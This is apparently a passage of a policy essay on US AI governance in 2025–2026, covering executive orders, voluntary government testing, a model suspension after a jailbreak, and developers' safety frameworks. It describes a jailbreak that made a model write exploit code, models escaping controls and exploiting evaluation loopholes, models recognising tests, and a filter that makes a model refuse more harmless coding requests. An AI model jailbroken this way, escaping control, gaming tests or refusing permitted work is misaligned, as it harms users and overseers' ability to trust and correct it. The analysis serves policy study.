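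President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), while the rule was still a proposal, so regular reporting never began. Commerce did not publish the answers to its survey, so outsiders do not know how frank they were or whether officials used them. There is no public evidence that a developer delayed or changed a release because of the order.

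It is hard to tell from the revocation whether compulsory reports had made developers more careful, because the duty had barely started and nobody outside the government has a record of what developers did before it ended. Developers went on publishing system cards and giving the government access to models, so they evidently had other reasons to test. Transparency scores fell between 2024 and 2025, but they measure what companies tell the public, and the reports to Commerce were confidential.

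The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that the order stretched the Defense Production Act beyond its text and history, objecting to the order's focus on collecting information and making companies disclose it. The ease of the revocation points to a different weakness, which is that a new president can cancel an executive order's duties with a signature before anyone learns whether they work.

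### Voluntary testing agreements

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026. Mythos could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own, and Anthropic restricted its release. CSIS reports that CAISI then signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

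These agreements provide a tester who doesn't work for the developer, which a system card lacks. But outsiders learn the results mostly from the developer. For example, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that CAISI researchers tested the safeguards on the Fable 5 model and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". A reader cannot tell from this how many attacks the researchers tried, how many worked or what result would have worried them. The voluntary agreements also give CAISI no power to hold back a model that does badly.

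Developers nevertheless did a good deal of safety work in this period. Before launching Fable 5, Anthropic had the American and British governments, private organisations and its own staff attack the safeguards for thousands of hours in total, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It also doubled the number of employees working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch by moving staff from other teams, though no federal rule required either step.

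Fear of a federal rule may still have contributed. After the Mythos announcement, Kevin Hassett, a senior White House economic adviser, said the administration was considering an order under which models would be released only "after they've been proven safe", which would have been close to a licensing requirement.

### The June 2026 order

Trump signed a much milder order on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directed agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days that would let developers give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. A draft from May had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

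The order expressly ruled out using this section to create a compulsory licence. It was formally weaker than Biden's order because it invited developers to take part instead of requiring them to. But it offered officials better information, because they could test a model themselves instead of relying on its developer's report.

The order is also narrow. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their ability to carry out or assist cyberattacks. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon would not be covered.

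Officials discussed the finished framework with companies on 4 August but did not publish it. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, a Wall Street Journal report (Ramkumar, 2026), describes an exemption for American open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. This is a strange gap for safety, because if a danger appears after release, a developer can switch off a closed model but cannot recall copies of an open one. Ramkumar also reports that executives, with a recent example in mind, thought it would be risky to skip the voluntary review.

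### A forced withdrawal and a requested delay

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

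The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could *jailbreak* Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

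Anthropic still changed its safeguards. It trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the reported technique, and says this works in over 99% of cases. The cost is that Fable 5 refuses more harmless requests during ordinary coding. Anthropic also promised the government:

- earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards
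- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse
- staff and computing power for joint testing and research
- help in developing a voluntary security standard for the industry.

Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Cybersecurity News reports that, in the letter lifting the controls, Commerce cited Anthropic's promises and reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke them. The promises are therefore voluntary only in a limited sense.

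On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to about 20 companies, whose participation the government had approved, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said it limited the release at the government's request, after previewing the models' capabilities for officials. CAISI carried out more tests, OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

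Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described its own case as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. However, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited release "bad news", and DW quoted a company statement that such a process should not become the long-term default.

### What the intervention achieved

The directive took a product used by hundreds of millions of people offline almost at once. No disclosure rule covered so far has had an effect as fast or as large. But a company that obeys an order to withdraw a model will always do so quickly, so the speed shows that the company complied and provides little evidence about safety.

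The gain in safety may have been small. If Anthropic is right, the government removed a widely used model for 19 days because of a technique that gave attackers only what they could get elsewhere, and the main technical result was a filter against that technique. The government may have had better reasons, but it published neither the directive nor its evidence, so the only detailed account comes from the company it acted against. Anthropic's promises of access and information could prove more valuable than the filter, although they partly extended work it was already doing.

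OpenAI's delay shows a different limit. Officials examined GPT-5.6 before its public release, but their review did not prevent the Hugging Face attack that same month, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol. A pre-release review does little to prevent harm from a model's use inside the company unless the reviewers also examine that use.

In the Anthropic case, information also led to action. A test result reached officials who had the power to act on it, and a developer changed its safeguards within weeks. Disclosure laws are meant to prompt this kind of response, but here the result came from another company's researchers, and the action depended on a power unrelated to disclosure.

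Acting so forcefully on a single finding could discourage developers from producing more. A developer that expects to lose its product over a minor jailbreak has a reason not to look for jailbreaks, or not to record them, much like the firms in the economic models that avoid testing when they cannot hide the results. Making prompt reporting a condition of lifting the controls reduces this problem for jailbreaks Anthropic already knows about, but does less to encourage it to look for others. A published severity scale would help more, because developers could report small problems without fearing the response to a large one. Anthropic has begun drafting such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easy it is to find.

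### The dispute over de facto licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the administration's steps have together created a licensing system in practice, though no single step did. The government now sets the standard that a powerful model must meet, influences who gets it early and can determine when the public gets it. Developers that saw what happened to Anthropic have little choice but to cooperate.

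The White House rejects this description. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for GPT-5.6, an official responded that "no such permission is required or granted". The official said companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models, and pointed to the clause in the June order that rules out licensing.

No rule makes developers obtain permission, so a developer could lawfully decline the review. But whether the review is voluntary in practice depends on what happens to a company that refuses, and the June directive gave companies reason to fear retaliation. The clearest evidence that it is voluntary would be a developer that declined the review, released a covered model and suffered no retaliation.

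Conner and others have three main objections to how the government used its power, and secrecy is the easiest to document. Conner (2026) points out in an October Lawfare article, *The Many Open Questions*, that because the framework is unpublished, it is unclear which models it covers, who may read it and whether developers may still share models with foreign governments. The last question matters for safety because Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5. The Information, a technology news site, reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework.

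Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a test of hacking ability could help developers train for it or help attackers. Tech Policy Press suggests that officials keep the tests classified but publish a simpler screen, such as an amount of computing power, so that developers know whether they face review. It is hard to see why officials should keep that screen secret too.

The second objection concerns political discretion. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Department of Defense over military use of its models, and in February the department had designated the company a supply chain risk. A commentator in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suspected that this feud explained the directive better than any fear of the model. Conner imagines a president secretly giving one political party early access to a new model and withholding it from the other. He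 concedes that another administration might have taken similar action against Anthropic's models for legitimate reasons.

The government also restricted OpenAI, with which it had no comparable quarrel, and this is some evidence against the theory that it restricted Anthropic because of a feud. But OpenAI received a request and limited its release for 13 days, while Anthropic received an order that made its models unavailable to everyone. The government published no criteria, so outsiders cannot tell whether the difference reflected the risk, the timing or the company. Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, called the approach an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS, and said the government had not hired the experts it needed.

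The directive's legal basis is also weak. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. That law lets Commerce tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. Applying this power to every foreign national, for a model with no previous export restrictions, was unprecedented. The law firm Greenberg Traurig also describes the directive as the first known use of export controls of this kind.

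According to another Just Security article, courts would quickly stop a compulsory permit system that had no plausible basis in statute. But a legally doubtful order can work without a court ever approving it, because a court can rule only if somebody sues, and a company losing customers every day has a strong reason to negotiate instead. Anthropic complied immediately and had its models back in less than three weeks, probably sooner than a lawsuit would have ended.

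These objections are to compulsion without public rules. Anthropic and Conner both want Congress to let the government block dangerous models. Anthropic wants the process to be "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Conner wants the power to be temporary and subject to compulsory disclosure, court review and possibly an override by Congress. Such a law would require developers to disclose their risks and the government to disclose its reasons.

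### The White House Accord

The administration's next step also relied on companies' consent. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. At the launch, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them, according to *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

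Like the 2023 voluntary commitments, the accord had no deadlines at first. The companies and the government's AI task force agreed on some at a meeting on 3 December, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
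| End of December 2026 | Appoint an outside auditor |
| End of December 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members review its compliance |

The accord goes beyond disclosure because companies agree to change how they work. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, the controls should keep models from accessing "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". This wording describes the summer's escapes well and covers how models behave inside companies, which a pre-release review can miss.

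The deadlines are also early. These companies promised to hire auditors within about three months of signing, whereas Illinois will not require annual audits until 2028. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The control standards are internal, so a company could meet the January deadline with undemanding standards, as it could under SB 53. Members of the company's own board will review its compliance.

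Outsiders will soon be able to check whether each company has named an auditor and announced a plan. It will take longer to find out whether the auditor can see internal test records, choose what to examine and report unfavourable findings. Those powers matter far more than when the company hired the auditor.

### Information and compulsion compared

The federal actions differed in what they demanded as well as in how binding they were.

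| Action | What the government wanted | Binding? | Visible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110 | Reports on models and tests | Yes | A compulsory survey, but no known change to a release |
| CAISI agreements | Access for testing | No | Five developers agreed |
| Order 14409 | Access up to 30 days before release to partners | No | Executives consider refusal risky |
| Directive to Anthropic | No access for foreign nationals | Yes | Two models offline at once, and a new safeguard within three weeks |
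| Request to OpenAI | A limited first release | Not formally | About 20 companies had the model for 13 days before the public did |
| Accord | Safety teams, auditors and controls | No | Six companies agreed to dates, the first of which is 31 December |

Biden's order and the directive to Anthropic were both binding, but only the directive visibly changed what a developer did with its models. This seems to be because a developer can obey a duty to report without changing its product, while an order restricting who may use the product changes its business immediately. OpenAI's case suggests that even a request can have a large effect if the company has just seen such an order issued.

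This pattern fits the economic argument that conduct changes when continuing it costs more, but six actions in three years are too few to prove it. More capable models could explain much of the sequence. Mythos alarmed the government and also gave Anthropic its own reasons for caution, since the company had restricted the model before the June order. Other laws were changing at the same time. California's took effect in January 2026, and the EU's powers to fine model developers took effect in August.

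The cases were also not independent of each other. OpenAI negotiated its release two weeks after the directive to Anthropic, so the two cases are closer to one event than two. Both concerned hacking, and a government might respond quite differently to a biological risk or to signs that a model was deceiving its developer.

The comparison also favours compulsion because compulsion's effects are easy to see. The public notices when a popular model becomes unavailable, but might never hear that a conversation with CAISI led a developer to test for another week or fix a flaw before launch.

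The August framework could eventually provide better evidence, because it covers some American developers and exempts others. CAISI or an outside auditor could record how long each company tests its models and how often it delays a release, then compare the changes at covered and exempt companies. The comparison would still be flawed, because the framework selects the models that are best at hacking, and their developers have more reason to be careful even without a review.

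## What developers did when rivals moved first

The race models predict that a developer with a close rival will give up precautions that slow it down. Nobody has measured this across frontier developers, so the best evidence comes from individual decisions where a company's promise, its later conduct and its explanation are all on record.

Such cases cannot show how often companies keep their promises, because journalists report a missing safety document but seldom one that arrives on time. Timing is also weak evidence that a rival influenced a decision. If four rivals each release a major model every two months, on unrelated dates, there is a 94% chance that at least one has done so in the past month, so almost every decision comes soon after a rival's release. A company's own statement that it takes rivals into account is stronger evidence, though it may be an excuse.

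### Late and missing safety documents

Three releases in 2025 drew attention because users got the model before the public got a safety document, if it got one at all.

| Model and release date | Relevant promise | What a rival had just done | Safety document | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March | Public reports on significant new models (White House pledge) | OpenAI launched an image generator the same day | Short model card after 22 days, longer report in late June | The first release was a preview |
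| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, 14 April | The same pledge | Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro | None at release, and apparently none planned | GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model |
| xAI's Grok 4, 9 July | A published safety framework (Seoul commitments) | Google had moved Gemini 2.5 Pro out of preview | Model card after six weeks | No detailed public explanation |

Google's announcement of Gemini 2.5 Pro did not mention safety, according to Transformer. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that the model still had no model card two weeks later, apparently breaching promises Google had made to the US government and at international summits. The card that followed was six pages long. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called it "meager", while Google called any suggestion that it had broken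 its commitments "inaccurate".

Google's defence rests on a policy in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), which is to publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models become generally available. A company with this policy can delay the report by extending the preview. After British lawmakers accused Google of a breach of trust, it replied that Britain's AI Security Institute and other outsiders had tested the model, according to Fortune (2025). That may well be true, since a late report does not prove late testing. But users had to decide whether to trust the model before they could read the results.

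OpenAI instead relied on a definition, telling TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" (excerpted in AllSides, 2025). The day after the model's release, OpenAI promised in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) to keep publishing its findings "with each frontier model release". Because OpenAI decided which models counted as frontier models, it could keep this promise without ever publishing a system card for GPT-4.1.

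Neither company blamed competition for its late documents. The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, and OpenAI's new framework favoured automated tests partly because they could keep up with more frequent releases. This fits the race models, but vague promises and overworked staff could also explain the delays.

Google has since become more punctual, at least for some important models. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the card for Gemini 3 Pro to 18 November 2025, the day the model was released. Criticism may have helped, but so may regulation, as the EU's duties had applied since August and Newsom had signed SB 53 in September. SB 53 defines a frontier model by computing power, so a company cannot escape the law's deadline for risk summaries by calling a model something else. The law should therefore make late documents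 rarer, though it may not improve safety.

### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework also anticipated a rival that releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to lower its own safeguards against the same danger if it:

- rigorously confirms what the rival has done
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
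- publicly acknowledges the change
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and shares information to support this claim.

An open adjustment is better than a secret one, and the last condition requires OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But the minimum still depends on the least careful company. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 8 out of 10 and a rival releases a similar model whose safeguards score 3. OpenAI could drop to 4 and still be more protective. If another rival then released a model that scored 1, OpenAI could drop to 2.

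The condition about overall risk is meant to limit such a slide, but it becomes easier to meet as existing risk rises. Once anyone can get help with a cyberattack from one poorly protected model, a second such model adds less risk. Under the framework, OpenAI's internal safety group is also supposed to consider the risk from rivals' models whenever it assesses safeguards, so a careless rival could affect a decision even without a formal adjustment.

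Under this clause, a rival that discloses proof of strong safeguards removes OpenAI's reason to weaken its own, but one that discloses weak safeguards gives OpenAI the evidence it needs to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when it appeared. OpenAI did not mention using the clause in its 2026 statements on its Astra model, so the clause is evidence that the company expected competitive pressure, not that it has lowered a safeguard.

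### What Anthropic dropped, kept and added

Anthropic had adopted a similar clause earlier. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, it promised to strengthen safeguards as models reached set levels of capability, and to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, trace the exception for rivals through each version. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency". From October 2024, the company could also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

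Anthropic revised the policy twice in 2025. In March it added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state with moderate resources to develop weapons, and split its threshold for automated AI research in two. It dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it had developed models at the level below. In May it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. Anthropic put ASL-3 safeguards into use that month.

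Anthropic gave a technical reason for the May change, though the timing looks convenient. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from many people bypassing a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal the weights. It did not cite competition in either revision.

Competition was central to the rewrite of February 2026. The changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) were:

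| Commitment | In version 3.0 |
|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards cannot keep risks acceptable | Dropped as a general commitment |
| Stronger security, able to stop states from stealing model weights | Now a recommendation for the whole industry |
| Specify safeguards two capability levels ahead | Reduced to one level |
| Argue in writing that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level AI researcher | Dropped, along with that threshold |
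| ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Kept, whatever rivals do |
| Ways for staff to report violations, and a yearly outside review of procedures | Kept |
| Risk reports every three to six months, covering some internal models | Added |
| A public roadmap of safety goals | Added, but the goals are not binding |
| Delays that depend on rivals' progress and safeguards | Added |

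Anthropic argued that if it paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen". Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME in an interview quoted by Futurism that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic (2026) separately gave two other reasons for the change. Tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. Some of the strongest safeguards, including security against the most capable states, were also more than any single company could achieve. These reasons would apply even without a close rival, so competition explains only part of the change.

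Williams and Freund, who write for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the loss of the pause commitment but came to see the update more favourably. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They also say the old policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a halt. This resembles the incentive not to test in the economic models. Their main worry about the lost commitment is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They add that a pause would have been a credible alarm, while a report that admits high risk and still justifies a release will attract much less attention.

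Anthropic therefore gave up a promise about its conduct and promised to publish more. It acknowledged that its "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals were based partly on the transparency approach it had promoted for legislation. Readers of the new risk reports will know more about Anthropic's models than before, but the company has made fewer promises about what it will do if those reports find serious risks.

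The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant rivals can make such an argument, it must wait until it can match their safeguards. Neither commitment covers a close race in which one rival is careless, which is where the pressure to rush is greatest. Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause in other cases. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so, but outsiders cannot easily hold it to this statement of intent.

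Verified disclosure could matter a great deal in the second situation, because the commitment applies only once Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant rival. If one rival stayed secretive, the commitment would not apply, even with good evidence from several careful companies.

The law may have limited power over such revisions. Anthropic now meets its legal duties through a separate compliance framework. OpenAI published its own compliance framework in May 2026 and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that "go beyond current legal requirements" (OpenAI (2026)). If California treats only the compliance documents as binding under SB 53, companies can keep their more ambitious promises in documents that the state cannot enforce.

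### How safety frameworks spread

Developers also copy each other's precautions. OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind followed in 2024. According to Williams and Freund, 11 companies besides Anthropic had one by March 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi criticizes Anthropic's rewrite of its own framework but credits the company with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to develop theirs.

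SB 53 and the EU's duties came later, so law cannot explain the first of these. Published frameworks probably helped, since they gave rivals a model to copy and critics a standard for comparison. Reputation gave rivals a reason to copy them. For companies that published after May 2024, the Seoul commitments are at least as good an explanation.

Writing a framework is much easier than delaying a model, however, and many of these frameworks commit developers to little. Anthropic reports that some other companies adopted filters against biological weapons similar to its own, which is better evidence that conduct spread too. The filters slow a release less than a pause does, and Anthropic found their cost reasonable, so precautions like these should spread most easily. Williams and Freund fear that weaker promises could spread in the same way, if other companies use Anthropic's rewrite as an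 excuse to drop their own pause commitments without publishing more in return.

### The Astra pause

OpenAI's work on Astra, a model it was preparing in summer 2026, is the best evidence that a developer can slow down while its closest rival carries on. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, that threshold was roughly the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

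On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this threshold. It paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August, it disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) a two-week pause in *reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

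OpenAI paused parts of its development over safety for the first time, Fortune (2026) reported. Four days earlier, Anthropic had said that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to go public, so delay could be expensive.

The pause was short and partial. OpenAI continued smaller training runs under tighter controls and restarted the largest one on 28 August. On 1 September, it classified the model as Critical, judged its safeguards sufficient and announced plans for a release (*Path to Astra*, 2026). A spokesperson put the delay at "a certain number of weeks", according to Fortune (2026). The new monitoring will cost more than the delay over time, since OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20% to the monitored models' computing use. A rival that skipped such monitoring would avoid that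 continuing expense.

Publication, law and reputation could each have contributed to OpenAI's decision to slow down, which the company attributed to its framework. The published threshold gave critics something specific to cite. In July, before the Astra announcement, several experts had told Fortune that the models behind the Hugging Face attack already seemed to meet it. Ignoring the threshold again would have been embarrassing for OpenAI.

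Legal pressure had also grown. The European Commission gained the power to fine model developers five days before the first announcement, and California could fine OpenAI for breaking its own framework. American lawmakers were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill at the time, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026). But OpenAI did not cite any of these laws as its reason for the pause.

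OpenAI also had to consider its employees. Several safety leaders had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused. OpenAI also had a direct interest in fixing its security, because a model that escaped its controls could damage the company's own systems. The Astra case is therefore a weaker guide to how developers would respond to dangers that fall almost entirely on people outside the company, such as biological attacks.

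The most plausible explanation is that the Hugging Face attack made the danger hard to dismiss, while the published framework made it awkward for OpenAI to continue as before. Without the attack, the same framework might have had less effect. OpenAI also chose the threshold, designed the safeguards and decided they were good enough. The framework said OpenAI expected to update its rules before any model became Critical, but on 18 August the company was still planning the update, and two weeks later it classified Astra under the existing rules. Freedman told Axios that how long such efforts last and how strong they are would depend on market pressure and how hard it is to verify a model's behaviour internally.

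### Requests for shared limits

People at AI companies increasingly asked for rules that would slow every company at once. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees urged the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was moving far faster than political institutions. In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger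 model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web, a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

By then, California and the EU required much of what these companies disclosed. If disclosure had made caution profitable, a careful developer could have slowed down alone and expected customers, investors and staff to reward it. Instead, the companies' leaders asked for limits that would also bind their rivals. The two-developer example leads us to expect this when publication doesn't change the rewards for rushing.

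Disclosure may still have helped create the demand for limits. The employees' letter appeared a week after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, and the later proposals followed a summer of similar admissions. This somewhat supports the argument that disclosure produces evidence for later rules, although nobody can tell how many people would have signed without those admissions.

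Self-interest makes the requests less reliable as evidence. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to control. Compulsory assessments and resident evaluators would burden small developers most, as would the monitoring that OpenAI wanted California to require. Companies may also propose moderate rules to avoid stricter ones, and they risk little by calling for a law while Congress shows no sign of passing it.

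The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A wait of 60 to 90 days would first delay whichever company had the strongest model, giving its rivals time to catch up. A company seeking only to protect its lead would be unlikely to suggest it. The employees' motives are mixed too, since many probably own shares that would lose value if their company alone slowed down but might lose much less if every company did. Their preference for joint limits could therefore come from real fear, financial interest or both. Actions that set a company back, such as the Astra pause, are better evidence of its priorities than its proposals are.

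A shared limit also needs a measure that companies cannot easily manipulate. OpenAI suggested *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Kaplan replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity was easy to game and missed much of what makes models capable. A developer could stay below the limit on text prediction while using reinforcement learning to make its model much better at hacking. Kaplan warned that the measure would push companies towards more of this training, which OpenAI had paused in August because its safeguards were not ready.

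## How far published safety tests can be trusted

Safety tests, like perplexity scores, can miss much of what matters about a model. Even an honest system card describes only how a model performed under test conditions, so readers have to judge how it will behave in use.

### From a test score to behaviour in use

Suppose a system card reports that a model solved a difficult hacking task in 5% of attempts and did not deceive the user in any of 300 simulated conversations. Despite these results, the model could be dishonest and good at hacking.

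The hacking score depends on how hard the evaluators tried to draw out the model's abilities, which researchers call *elicitation*. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Better instructions might raise the success rate of each attempt, and so might better *scaffolding*, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. A developer that would rather not find a danger can simply stop after a weak attempt at elicitation.

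A model that deceives users in 1% of conversations still has about a 5% chance of completing an honesty test of 300 simulated conversations without a lapse. In a million real conversations, it would deceive users in about 10,000. These figures assume that the simulated conversations are a fair sample of real ones. If they were all about customer service, they would be a poor guide to how the model behaves when it writes software unsupervised.

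Readers also need to know which version of the model the evaluators tested, and with which safeguards. A test with the safeguards switched on shows little about what a thief could do with stolen weights.

For dangerous abilities, a low score is usually weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that failed a task might have succeeded with more help. High scores can mislead too, because models increasingly exploit loopholes in evaluations, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report*. They add that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

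### What evaluation reports leave out

In *Audit Cards* (2025), Staufer, Reuel and colleagues examined whether evaluators give readers enough information to interpret their results. They reviewed 25 earlier works to decide what a good report should contain, then scored 20 reports on frontier models, published between 2023 and 2025 by developers and outside evaluators. For each subject, a report got 2 for thorough coverage, 1 for minimal coverage and 0 for none.

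| What a reader needs to know | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| Limitations of the evaluation | 1.30 |
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Why they chose those methods | 1.10 |
| Whether anyone reviewed the work, and how to query it | 1.10 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What they assumed | 0.56 |
| What access, time and money they had | 0.35 |
| Who selected and paid them | 0.15 |

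Only seven of the 20 reports contained any information about access and resources, and only three about selection and payment. These omissions make good results hard to interpret. Finding no danger after two days with a public chatbot is much weaker evidence than finding none after two months with the model's weights, but a reader who does not know what access the evaluators had cannot tell the two apart.

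Reports by outside evaluators scored only slightly higher than those by developers, averaging about 1.0 across seven reports compared with 0.8 across 13, based on the individual scores that Staufer and colleagues list. None of the seven included anything about the evaluators' selection or payment, although outside evaluators are useful largely because they are independent.

The scores measure how fully evaluators described their work, not the quality of that work. For example, a report could get full marks for review by explaining that no review took place. The most recent report scored dates from February 2025, so newer system cards may be more complete.

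Staufer and colleagues also looked at 21 governance frameworks, including the EU AI Act and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and found that most lacked guidance on rigorous reporting. SB 53, which came later, requires large developers to summarise the role of outside evaluators, but a developer could do this without revealing how little those evaluators saw.

### Models that recognise tests

A fuller report would not solve the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Britain's AI Security Institute tested a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developer intends (AI Security Institute, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

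Anthropic's own figure for the same model is 43%, but it measures something narrower. Investigators reviewed transcripts of automated tests using tools that read a model's internal states, and an AI judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Anthropic counted only scores of 6 or more, which meant that awareness of the test had shaped a choice the model made. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even whether the behaviour gets better or worse.

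That estimate matters more than either percentage. A model that behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, as Anthropic wants Claude to, could recognise every test without making the results less reliable.

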